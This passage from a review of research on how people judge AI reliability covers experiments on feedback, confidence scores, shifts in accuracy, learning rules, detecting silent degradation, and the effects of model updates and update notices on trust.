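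At the end, participants rated how often the advisor had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, which was the closest measure to a reliability estimate. In Experiment 1, with feedback, the average ratings were 3.0 for the advisor with the perfect record, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the one that had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, without feedback, they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0. So people without feedback sensed that the best advisor made fewer mistakes, but they could not tell the other two apart, and sensing this had no visible effect on whether they followed the best advisor's advice.

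People also seem to start with a high opinion of an AI advisor. In Experiment 4, participants adopted the language model's answer in 83% of the first conversations in which the two disagreed, before it had any record. The figure was 90% after four correct answers, an increase that could be due to chance, and 55% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust by seeing errors and gain little by seeing successes. That conclusion is not certain, because a fairer comparison, which evened out how often the advisor was arguing for the truth, showed a gain from 74% to 90%. With human advisors, participants adopted the answer 50% of the time at first and hardly more often after a perfect record.

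If that is right, someone who never finds out which answers were wrong will tend to keep a high opinion of a system regardless of how it performs. The experiments can't show how well people would tell less extreme systems apart. An assistant that is right 75% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting four answers right in a row, so even an ideal judge would often confuse it with a perfect assistant.

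### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. A user who learns what the scores mean can tell good answers from bad ones, an ability called resolution, even if she has no clear idea of the overall error rate.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) isolated this kind of learning. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. Neither watching the dots nor always trusting the AI helped, because each colour had the same number of dots and the AI was right half the time. Participants could only do better than chance by learning from feedback how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

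The relation between the AI's confidence and its accuracy differed across four groups. In the standard group, answers with confidence above 50% were probably right and those below were probably wrong. The threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. For the last group, the researchers reversed the scores, so low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
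|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

An ideal observer would have scored 97%. The participants came fairly close in the first three groups, and it made little difference whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither.

People had far more trouble learning from the reversed scores. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they got 60% or less right over the last 20 trials. By this rule, 44% of the reversed group failed to learn, compared with less than 15% of each other group. The rule can misclassify people, since someone guessing at random has a 13% chance of scoring above 60%, and someone with a true accuracy of 70% has a 23% chance of scoring 60% or less. But errors of that size could not explain the whole difference between the groups.

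Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to each person's choices to infer what the non-learners believed. Everyone seemed to start by assuming that higher confidence means higher accuracy. By the end, the learners in the reversed group believed that higher confidence meant lower accuracy, while the non-learners, on average, treated confidence as unrelated to accuracy. Participants also appeared to trust the AI a little too much at first, treating an answer given with 50% confidence as about 65% likely to be right.

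These participants learned much faster than those who used a slider after each trial in the grammar, travel and photograph tasks. This may be because they had 50 trials of one kind instead of 10, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones very clearly, and each correct judgement earned them a cent. Their learning may also have been easier to detect because they chose "correct" or "wrong" instead of adjusting a number, so even a small change of mind could affect their choices. This makes it more plausible that some of the people who didn't move their sliders were learning too, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

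Confidence scores may also be the evidence people can use best, because each answer comes with one and people get feedback while they still remember the score. To learn an overall error rate, people have to combine many results over time, and the slider experiment suggests that they do this poorly.

### When an error comes and how serious it is

If a system's accuracy is constant, the order of its errors carries no information about that accuracy. One error in 14 answers gives the same estimate whether it comes first or last.

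Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 participants 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified as harmless or dangerous. Some participants played a military operator looking for security risks, and others played a social media moderator protecting children. The AI made either no errors or one false alarm. The false alarm came first, last or at a random point, and was either serious or minor according to ratings the researchers had collected from other people. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

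Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious errors and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, but was 3.35 when a minor error came last, so late errors did not reduce trust in general. The effect of a late, serious error appeared clearly only among people playing military operators, and each combination of role, timing and severity had about 23 people. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no error, the evidence that the effect of timing depends on severity became weaker (p = 0.08). Timing and severity still had separate effects, but these only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

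These results do not show that people misjudged the error rate, because trust, unlike reliability, can reasonably depend on how much harm an error does. Someone may know that a system was right 13 times out of 14 and still refuse to rely on it because it mistook a harmless object for a military threat. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The effect of timing is harder to justify. If people lost trust after a late error because they thought the system was getting worse, their trust should also have fallen after minor errors, and it did not.

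Researchers would need to ask for an error rate as well as a trust rating to separate the two explanations. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines how sensitive and how well calibrated users' reliability estimates are when their experience with a decision aid varies, and when its errors are easier or harder to notice. Like Chloe's forecasts for the ten AI tools, such estimates can be sensitive to differences between systems and still be badly calibrated.

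### Why a constant accuracy makes the task easier

The dots experiment typically took participants about nine minutes, and the image experiment took about 14. The support team has to remember how a system behaved two months earlier and combine a few errors spread over hundreds of routine uses, which no participant had to do. Its members may also forget correct answers and remember embarrassing ones, which would distort their estimate. A short session gives little chance to observe this distortion.

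When participants got feedback, it was also unusually good, because it was immediate, always correct, and covered every answer. Once the support team stops checking, it will hear mainly from customers who complain. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may write in, but one who wrongly receives a refund probably won't. The complaints would then be a biased sample, so the team could get the error rate wrong even if it updated on them perfectly.

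Constant accuracy also makes slow updating look less harmful than it may be. If the AI's accuracy stays at 60%, a person who adjusts her estimate half as much as she should will still get close to 60% eventually, while a person who reacts to every error will keep being misled by chance. If the accuracy can change, the slow learner may still be approaching the old figure after the change.

Participants in these experiments also don't need to form a belief about how long the AI's accuracy will last. If asked how likely the next answer is to be correct, a participant who expects the AI to stay 90% reliable for years will say 90%, and so will one who expects it to become unreliable next month.

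## Experiments in which accuracy changes without warning

Someone who keeps a running count of right and wrong answers will estimate a constant error rate well. If the rate can change, they must also decide how much of the old count still applies. Several experiments have tested this judgment by changing an automated aid's accuracy partway through without telling participants. Most of the aids were simple scripted programs, not modern AI models.

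### Advice that gets better and worse

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had Australian undergraduates sort ships on a map into six types, using written rules. For each ship, students picked a type, stated their confidence, saw an automated recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct type and used a slider to estimate the automation's reliability, rather than their trust in it, by answering "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

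Hutchinson and colleagues used the same task in a companion experiment, published as *The perception of automation reliability and acceptance of automated advice*. Between them, the two papers cover eight groups of about 30 students each:

| Group | True accuracy of the recommendations |
|---|---|
| High, then middling | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| Low, then middling | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
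| Constant | 75% for 160 ships |
| Switching, high first | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 ships each |
| Switching, low first | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 ships each |
| Large drop | 90% for 40 ships, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| Medium drop | 90% for 40 ships, 50% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| Small drop | 90% for 40 ships, 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

The researchers didn't warn the students about the changes, but they told the three "drop" groups at the start that the automation had been right 90% of the time.

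On average, the students' estimates moved in the right direction but too slowly. In the companion experiment, students started with estimates that were too low. When the accuracy changed to 75%, estimates from both the group that had seen 90% and the group that had seen 60% moved towards 75% but didn't reach it. In the other paper, students who had received poor advice for a while gave lower estimates afterwards, even when the advice was good again.

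Some delay is unavoidable, because a few errors can be bad luck. Suppose an ideal judge knows the accuracy before and after a possible drop, and concludes that accuracy has dropped once the results are 100 times more probable under the lower accuracy than under the old one. For a drop from 90% to 30%, each wrong recommendation multiplies this ratio by 7 (70% divided by 10%), and each right one divides it by 3. The judge would need only four or five ships on average to detect that drop, about nine for a drop to 50%, and about 30 for a drop to 70%. The small drop lasted only 40 ships, so even this judge would have spent most of it unsure whether anything had changed.

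The students also reacted strongly to the latest result, lowering their estimates just after a wrong recommendation. A single error is weak evidence of a change in accuracy, and in these experiments it was a misleading guide to the next recommendation because the researchers had fixed the number of errors in each short block of ships. At 90% accuracy in the drop groups, for example, exactly one recommendation in every ten was wrong, so after that error the rest of the block was certain to be right. The students had no way of knowing this, but even with ordinary random errors, the same reaction would make their estimates fluctuate for no good reason.

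The slider returned to 50% before every question, which may have pulled estimates somewhat towards the middle and made students look too pessimistic about accurate advice. But that can't explain why the group coming down from 90% also stopped short of 75%.

Students accepted more advice when they rated the automation's reliability above their own, but after a period of low reliability, their acceptance rates and their estimates diverged. In the group that started at 60%, acceptance followed the automation's true accuracy more closely than the students' estimates did. This may be because students had already classified each ship themselves, so they could reject a recommendation that looked wrong without a good idea of how often the automation erred.

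### How people weight old and new results

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 240 students' estimates from these experiments to find out what rule the students seemed to follow. The researchers excluded 20 other students who appeared not to be engaging with the question, for example because they left the slider at 50% more than half the time.

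A standard description of this kind of learning is the *delta rule*:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 100% if the recommendation was right and 0% if it was wrong. The term in brackets measures how surprising the result was, and α, the learning rate, is the share of that surprise that goes into the new estimate. Suppose a student starts at 80% with a learning rate of 0.2. If the next recommendation is right, the surprise is 20 points, and her estimate rises by 4 points to 84%. If the following one is wrong, the surprise is 84 points, and her estimate falls by about 17 points to 67%. Another error lowers it to 54%, and two correct recommendations then raise it to 63% and 70%.

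This student never stores a count of past results, but her estimate still reflects them. A new result has a weight of 20%, which shrinks by a fifth with each later result and is about 2% after ten more ships. The beta method gives every result the same weight, however old it is.

A higher learning rate lets a person adjust to changes faster but makes her estimates less stable. With a rate of 0.35, she closes half the gap to a new accuracy level in fewer than two ships, but if the accuracy stays at 75%, chance typically puts her estimates about 20 points off. With a rate of 0.03, chance typically puts them only about 5 points off, but closing half the gap takes 23 ships.

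The rule that fitted the students best combines two learning rates. It assumes that a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than some threshold, she takes this as a sign that something has changed and reports the fast one. For the students who switched between 95% and 55% and started high, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 30 points for the threshold. Applied to the same five results, the two versions give these estimates:

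| Result | One learning rate (0.2) | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported under the two-speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right | 84% | 81% | 87% | 81% |
| Wrong | 67% | 78% | 57% | 78% |
| Wrong | 54% | 76% | 37% | 37% |
| Right | 63% | 77% | 59% | 77% |
| Right | 70% | 77% | 73% | 77% |

After two errors in a row, the reported estimate falls from 78% to 37%, and one correct answer brings it back to 77%. People who behave like this overreact to short runs of errors but are slow to learn about lasting changes.

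The slow rate alone would produce much of the lag that Hutchinson and colleagues observed. The average fitted starting value for the same group was 74%. A student who started there and updated only at the slow rate would on average end the four stages at 89%, 65%, 86% and 64%. The true figures were 95%, 55%, 95% and 55%.

A single learning rate could not account for both patterns. When Strickland and colleagues fitted one, it predicted too small a reaction to the latest result, and raising it to match that reaction made the predicted long-run learning too fast. People can react sharply to the latest result and still learn too little from the last 40, which helps to reconcile the ship experiments with the finding of Biswas and colleagues that people moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

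Strickland and colleagues compared eight rules, using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. The two-speed rule came first in seven of the eight groups, and in the eighth it missed first place only because of one student with unusual answers. The equal-weight Bayesian rule did badly in every group. The students may still have been reasoning sensibly, because giving more weight to recent results makes sense when the accuracy may change.

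The students differed widely, which the averages don't show. One rule fit clearly better than the others for 83% of the students, but which rule fit best varied between them. Depending on the group, the two-speed rule clearly fit best for 17% to 48% of these students. For 4% to 37%, the best fit was a rule Strickland and colleagues call "if it ain't broke", in which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then make a large correction.

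Some students appeared not to learn at all. Among students whose answers clearly fitted one rule best, that rule involved no learning for 47% in the group whose advice dropped to 70% accuracy, compared with 4% in the group whose advice dropped to 30%. These percentages are rough because they represent only about 9 of 19 students and 1 of 23. Learning about a small, temporary change is also hard to detect from answers, so some students who seemed not to learn may have learned a little. Still, a fall from 90% to 70% accuracy triples the number of errors, which would be a serious problem for most users.

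The form of the question may affect how people appear to learn. Strickland and colleagues cite research suggesting that a slider that starts at the person's last answer discourages small changes, because leaving it there takes no effort. In the ship experiments, the slider started at 50% each time, so students had to enter their belief again. This could be one reason the students changed their estimates more often than Biswas and colleagues' participants, who left theirs unchanged after about two-thirds of trials.

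### Noticing a small loss

In the ship experiments, participants were asked for a number after every case. In practice, a person monitoring a system usually has to decide whether it has become worse and whether to tell anyone. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this decision in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, with data from 60 people who used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches.

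Each participant went through 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with 60 training trials, or 100 if needed, in which the participant learned how reliable the aid was. The starting reliability was either 75% or 90%. In the next 100 trials, reliability was either unchanged or lower by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had permanently fallen. In half the scenarios the aid's errors were false alarms about scratches, and in the other half, missed scratches, but the later analysis does not separate the two.

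Tan and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability that a participant had pressed the button by a given trial. They worked in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. By trial 100, the fitted curves were:

- from 75%: log-odds of a report = −0.788 + 0.312 × loss in points
- from 90%: log-odds of a report = −2.359 + 0.514 × loss in points

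Tan and colleagues define the *detection threshold* as the loss at which the curve reaches log-odds of zero, or a 50% chance. The threshold is about 4.6 points when starting from 90% (2.359 divided by 0.514) and about 2.5 points when starting from 75%.

The same equations give the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of a report when nothing has changed. With a loss of zero, log-odds of −2.359 correspond to a probability of 8.6%, and log-odds of −0.788 to 31%. The curves for shorter periods give the rest of this table:

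| Trials so far | Threshold from 75% | Threshold from 90% | False alarms from 75% | False alarms from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points | 2% | 1% |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points | 7% | 2% |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points | 14% | 4% |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points | 31% | 9% |

The thresholds above 10 points are extrapolations, because no participant faced a loss that large. If a system suddenly became 16 points worse, people might notice well before trial 20. Even the thresholds at 100 trials depend on the assumed shape of the curve, since the experiment tested only losses of 0, 5 and 10 points.

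Once false alarms are taken into account, participants who started at 90% accuracy were better at telling losses from non-losses than those who started at 75%. A 5-point loss raised the chance of a report from 9% to 55% for those starting at 90%, and from 31% to 68% for those starting at 75%. The thresholds alone suggest that people notice a small loss more easily in a mediocre system than in a good one, but the participants who started at 75% were also much more likely to report a loss that had not happened. Someone who pressed the button at random often enough would also have a low threshold.

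Statistically, a fall in accuracy of five percentage points stands out more clearly in a system that rarely errs. A fall from 90% to 85% raises the expected errors in 100 trials from 10 to 15, and chance typically moves the starting figure by 3. A fall from 75% to 70% raises them from 25 to 30, but chance typically moves the starting figure by more than 4. Tan and colleagues suggest that good early performance also makes people more inclined to dismiss errors as chance. In their summary of the original paper on the experiment, *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* (2026), participants whose system started at 90% accuracy were slower to report a failure but more accurate.

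An ideal test provides a useful comparison. Suppose a judge knows the starting reliability exactly, counts the errors in 100 trials, and raises the alarm if there are too many. If her alarm level gives the same false-alarm rate as the participants had, the results are:

| | No loss | 5-point loss | 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical participant, from 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| Counting test, from 75% | 31% | 73% | 95% |
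| Typical participant, from 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |
| Counting test, from 90% | 9% | 57% | 93% |

The typical participant seems to do almost as well as the ideal counting test, and slightly better in one cell. This is implausibly good, because participants had to learn the starting reliability from a limited number of training trials and decide as the results came in, whereas the test is given the starting reliability and uses all the results. Error in the fitted curves may partly explain this. The trials may also have been more regular than coin tosses. If the researchers fixed the number of errors in each scenario, as Hutchinson and colleagues did for each block of ships, a perfect counter could have detected every loss of reliability, and the participants' performance would be much less impressive by comparison.

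The coefficients describe a participant with an average readiness to press the button, but people varied widely. With a starting accuracy of 75%, the false-alarm rate by trial 100 would be about 75% for someone one standard deviation readier than average and about 6% for someone one standard deviation less ready. Averaged over all participants, with a starting accuracy of 90%, the curves imply false alarms in 18% of scenarios without a loss, and reports in 53% of scenarios with a 5-point loss and 86% with a 10-point loss. A counting test with the same false-alarm rate would detect 73% of the 5-point losses and 97% of the 10-point losses. A manager who receives reports from many inspectors therefore gets worse information than the figures for a typical inspector suggest, unless she knows who reports easily and who doesn't.

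Other conditions of the experiment helped the participants, who knew that reliability might fall, had just learned the starting level, and checked every output. Losses were also common, occurring in two-thirds of the scenarios. If only one period in 20 contained a 5-point loss, about three-quarters of the typical participant's reports of a loss would be false alarms, even when reliability started at 90%. The counting test could not solve this problem either, because 100 results are too few to detect a drop from 90% to 85% with the usual error rates, which takes 253 checks.

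In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), participants monitored a simulated robotic arm in virtual reality. As the title indicates, they had trouble recognising and understanding changes in the arm's reliability, which is consistent with the ship experiments.

### After a bad spell

If a system's accuracy recovers, people should raise their estimates of its reliability again. Experiments suggest that they often do so slowly, although some of this slowness may be reasonable.

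In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had participants identify the dominant colour in a display with help from an automated recommendation. Over 300 trials, the recommendation's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another. Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose too. They conclude that trust is hard to recover once people have used a system with low reliability.

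Participants could produce the same pattern just by counting results. Suppose a participant expects 80% reliability at first, then judges the system by the share of its recommendations that have been correct so far. If reliability rises steadily from 50% to 100%, that share is 75% by the end, so she thinks less of the system than she did at the start, although it is now perfect. If reliability rises steadily from 70% to 100%, the share is 85%, and she thinks more of it. Her mistake would be to give old results as much weight as new ones, and she need not be especially reluctant to forgive errors. The study measured trust and not estimated reliability, so it can't show whether participants made that mistake.

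The larger effect of errors compared with successes also needs careful interpretation. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants picked out images they had seen before, with help from an automated aid, and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. But the delta rule predicts a difference like this even with the same learning rate for both, because an error is more surprising when someone expects the aid to be right most of the time. Someone who expects it to be right 80% of the time will lower her estimate four times as far after an error as she raises it after a success.

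In the same study, the aid's failures reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and its successes raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. This result is harder to defend as learning about the aid, because the aid's accuracy does not depend on whether a participant needed it on a given trial. But trust can also reflect how useful the aid has been, so these ratings may not show a mistaken belief about its error rate.

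Confident errors may do particularly lasting damage to trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a game in which people bet on an AI's answers after seeing its stated confidence. A few wrong answers with misleading confidence scores reduced trust and made people play worse, and recovery was very slow. Caution after such errors is partly justified, because they show that the AI is sometimes wrong and that its confidence scores don't reliably indicate when. Bets have an advantage over trust ratings because players lose something when they judge badly, but bets also depend on how much risk players are willing to take.

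The kind of failure also matters. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) measured beliefs through bets that participants placed before and after watching a video of a robot. It compared slips (badly executed actions), lapses (forgotten steps) and mistakes (wrong plans). Perceived reliability fell by 3.4 points after a slip and 2.5 after a lapse, but hardly changed after a mistake involving a thermos. The evidence for a difference between the failures was weak (p = 0.034). Nearly half of the participants who saw a slip or a lapse said in their own words that the failure was a reason to bet against the robot, compared with 5 of 26 who saw the thermos mistake and 3 of 30 who saw a similar mistake with a stapler.

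People can reasonably treat failures differently if those failures have different implications for the next task. A robot that drops one object may well drop another, whereas a bad plan for a thermos may be irrelevant to other objects. But people who give less weight to bad plans for this reason could overlook a real decline in a system whose errors come from them.

People may become more watchful after a failure only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects that were not obvious. When such a defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants dealt with it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they did so in only 1 of 11. This resembles the two-speed rule, under which a single correct result can cancel the effect of two errors. But only six participants had a correct task in between, and the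 paper describes the result as suggestive. The study also measured how well people checked the work, and someone may stop checking carefully without becoming more confident in the agent.

### When people react too much and when too little

Some people in these experiments overreact, some underreact, and some do both. Cade Massey and George Wu offered an explanation in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). Their participants watched coloured balls being drawn from one container, and at any point the draws could switch to a second container with a different mixture of colours. Participants knew both mixtures and the chance of a switch, and after each draw they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

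Participants reacted too little when switches were frequent and the two mixtures were very different, and too much when switches were rare and the mixtures were similar. Massey and Wu attribute this to *system neglect*, in which people focus on the signals they have just seen and pay too little attention to how often the system producing them changes and how informative each signal is.

How strongly two errors in a row suggest that an AI system has become less reliable depends on how likely a change was and how large it would be. Suppose a system starts out 90% reliable and a user sees it get its first two answers wrong. In one setting, the chance of a change is 0.5% per answer, and a change would lower reliability to 80%, making an error twice as likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a change has happened is about 1% after the first error and 3% after the second. In another setting,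 the chance of a change is 10% per answer, and a change would lower reliability to 30%, making an error seven times as likely. The probability is about 44% after the first error and 87% after the second. A user who estimates 40% after two errors in both settings overreacts badly in the first and underreacts badly in the second.

The ship experiments show signs of the same neglect. Strickland and colleagues found that the learning rates mostly differed little between groups. Students whose advice was always 75% accurate had an average slow rate of 0.01, a fast rate of 0.44 and a threshold of 31 points. For those whose advice switched between 95% and 55% and started high, the figures were 0.03, 0.35 and 30. A student who had worked out that the system was stable would react much less to a couple of errors than one whose system kept changing. But the students had to work out whether their system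 was stable from 160 ships at most, whereas Massey and Wu's participants had been told how often changes happened.

Tan and colleagues' results are less consistent with this pattern. The 31% false-alarm rate when accuracy started at 75% could reflect overreaction to noisy signals. It could also reflect participants noticing that drops in accuracy were common in that experiment, in which case they were right to report them readily.

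Most users of AI systems are closer to the setting in which Massey and Wu found overreaction, at least between updates. They see many answers for each change in the system, and a single error is weak evidence of a change. If an unannounced change makes the system much worse, these users may react too slowly, because without notice of a new version they don't know when to discard the old record.

Massey and Wu's participants gave the hazard rate too little weight when judging whether a change had already happened, even though they knew what it was. Predicting when the next change will come depends even more on the hazard rate, and users of AI systems usually have to estimate it themselves.

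## Experiments in which a new version replaces the old one

In the experiments with ships and phone screens, an aid's errors became more or less frequent. When a provider replaces a model, the new one can also make errors on different kinds of question. Someone who has learned where the old model goes wrong may then be worse off with a more accurate one.

### How a better model can make an estimate worse

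Suppose the support team tests its model on 100 warranty questions. The model gets 90 right, and all ten errors are about refurbished products, so the team answers questions about refurbished products itself and sends out the model's other answers unread. Then the provider releases a new version that gets 95 of the same questions right. It makes no mistakes about refurbished products, but it gets five questions about gifts wrong that the old version got right.

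| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 85 | 5 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 0 |

The update harms the team that knew more about the model, which goes from sending out no wrong answers to sending out five for every 100 questions. Another team never noticed the problem with refurbished products and sent out everything, so the update helps it by cutting its wrong answers from ten to five.

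The first team still thinks the model is right 90% of the time, which is now too low. It also thinks nearly all the answers it doesn't read are correct, but now only 94% of them are. If the staff still glance at what the model writes about refurbished products, they will see only improvement.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) measures this kind of disruption with a *compatibility score*, the share of the cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In this example, the new model gets 85 of those 90 cases right, so it scores 94%. An update that corrected five of the old errors and added no new ones would also be 95% accurate, but would score 100%.

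The score is hard to interpret without the two models' accuracies. In this example, all five of the new model's errors are new, and the score is 94%. That is the lowest score this pair could have, because two models that get 90 and 95 of the same 100 cases right must both be right on at least 85 of them. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the new model's errors are new, which isn't so here. A user needs to know how many errors are new and which questions they affect.

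Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training classifiers on 200 examples and their replacements on 5,000. The classifiers predicted whether convicts would reoffend, whether hospital patients would die, and whether borrowers would default. The replacements always ranked cases by risk better than the originals did, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The full version of the paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), likewise concludes that current training methods don't produce compatible updates.

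Such low scores are unlikely for a system that is already good. If an update doesn't lower accuracy, a score of 40% is possible only when the old model was right at most about 62% of the time, and the score can't fall below 89% when the old model was right 90% of the time. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is also an extreme update.

Developers can reduce the number of new errors by training against them. Bansal and colleagues multiplied the penalty for an error by 1 + λ on cases the old model got right, where λ is a number the developer chooses. Up to a point, this made the replacements more compatible with little loss in performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance considerably.

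### A game with a changing assistant

The main experiment on how such updates affect people dates from 2019, before chat assistants came into general use. Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to play a game in which they decided whether each of 150 box-like objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The players couldn't work out the answers, which were randomly generated, but they could learn when Marvin made mistakes, for example on all blue squares. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could also choose to have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing.

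After 75 objects, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI system, from 80% to 85%. For one group of players, the rule describing Marvin's errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, after which Marvin might err only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to err on objects it used to get right. Compared with players who got no update, those with the compatible update did better and those with the incompatible update did worse, even though their Marvin was more accurate.

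The payoffs made that result likely. A player who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn $2.40 from 75 objects at 80% accuracy and $2.55 at 85%. Accepting one wrong answer cost 16 cents, so a single new error could cancel the 15-cent gain from the update. With a milder penalty, players might have earned more with the more accurate Marvin. Their performance stabilised once they had adjusted to the update. They could adjust because they saw the result of every decision, whereas the support team doesn't read the answers about gifts.

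It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Marvin made mistakes on objects that players could recognise by colour, shape and size. If a language model's mistakes follow no pattern that users can see, users will have learned less about where it errs, so an update will disrupt less of what they know. The later experiments below used simple classifiers, scripted aids and game-playing agents, so they don't resolve this.

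### Choosing between the old version and the new one

A user who knows about an update may be able to compare the two versions before switching. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied how well people make this comparison. Its 280 participants helped improve an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The researchers then offered to replace it with whichever agent from a small ready-made set best matched the corrections. They told participants that updates could make the agent better or worse.

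Three groups watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the agents on the board where its members had made their corrections, one on a random board, and one on the board where the agents' scores differed most. A fourth group received only a text notice, and the update took effect automatically. The researchers averaged each agent's score over 18 boards to find out which was better.

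When the update had made the agent worse, people chose correctly 72.7% of the time if they saw the board with the largest difference, but only 42.0% of the time if they saw the board they had corrected. The second group therefore kept the worse agent more than half the time.

Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people tending to assume that an update is an improvement. But the choice of board could explain part of it. The new agent was the best match for corrections made on that board, so it was likely to look good there. In the group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved the average over all 18 boards. Some people who accepted a harmful update had probably just watched the new agent play better than the old one. The support team would make the same mistake if it tested a new version only on questions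 customers had complained about.

The most useful demonstration is also the hardest for a user to arrange. To find the board with the largest difference, a user would have to score both agents on many boards, and could then compare the average scores instead. A provider with test results for both versions could find such cases and show them to its customers.

Participants gave all three kinds of demonstration similar satisfaction ratings. They rated the corrected board highest for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, but that board was a poor guide to whether the agent had improved overall. So customers may say they are happy with a provider's explanation of an update and still have misjudged the update.

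The group that received only a notice never chose between the agents, so the study can't show how well people judge an update from a notice alone.

### What people infer from a notice

Solomon and colleagues write that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, citing a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues but giving no figures. Two other experiments they cite give more detail about how people respond when they hear of an update.

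In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had identified shapes or animals correctly. Half the items were familiar, such as circles or dogs, so participants could spot mistakes. The rest were obscure animals or invented shapes. The AI was right about 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, four groups each read a different message in the AI's name: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the underlying model had been updated. A fifth group read no message.

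On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals while the AI was less accurate. When its accuracy recovered, trust recovered only partly among people who read no message, but rose above its starting level among those who read that the AI had been updated. After adjusting for earlier trust, the gap between the two groups was about 0.7 points.

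The AI was no more accurate at the end than at the beginning, so better performance can't explain why trust ended higher. Someone who believed the announcement could sensibly disregard the period of poor performance, but that would only return her trust to roughly its starting level. The announcement also acknowledged that trust had fallen and expressed the hope of regaining it. A brief entry in a list of software changes might have much less effect.

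In this experiment, accuracy improved after every announcement. Pareek and colleagues didn't test announced updates that changed nothing or made the AI worse, the cases where the extra trust would do the most harm.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, told all participants that the model had been updated and varied how much its explanations changed. In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, with help from an AI that highlighted the two features that most influenced its prediction. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced the update. For the next 15, everyone saw the same predictions. One group saw the features the old model would have highlighted, another saw partly different ones, and a third saw almost entirely different ones. Two further experiments, with 394 and 412 people, used the same design for predicting whether borrowers would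 repay loans.

The amount of change in the explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the AI, but it did seem to affect their beliefs. People who thought the explanations had changed more tended to think the new model was more accurate, even though nobody had told them which predictions were right. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements and take a bigger visible change as a sign of a bigger improvement.

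That conclusion is tentative because it comes from comparing people's questionnaire answers, and some people may simply give high ratings to everything. The analysis also covered only those who had correctly learned how the old model worked, 98 of the 361 people in the mushroom experiment. Because everyone heard about the update, the experiments can't separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of using the model for longer.

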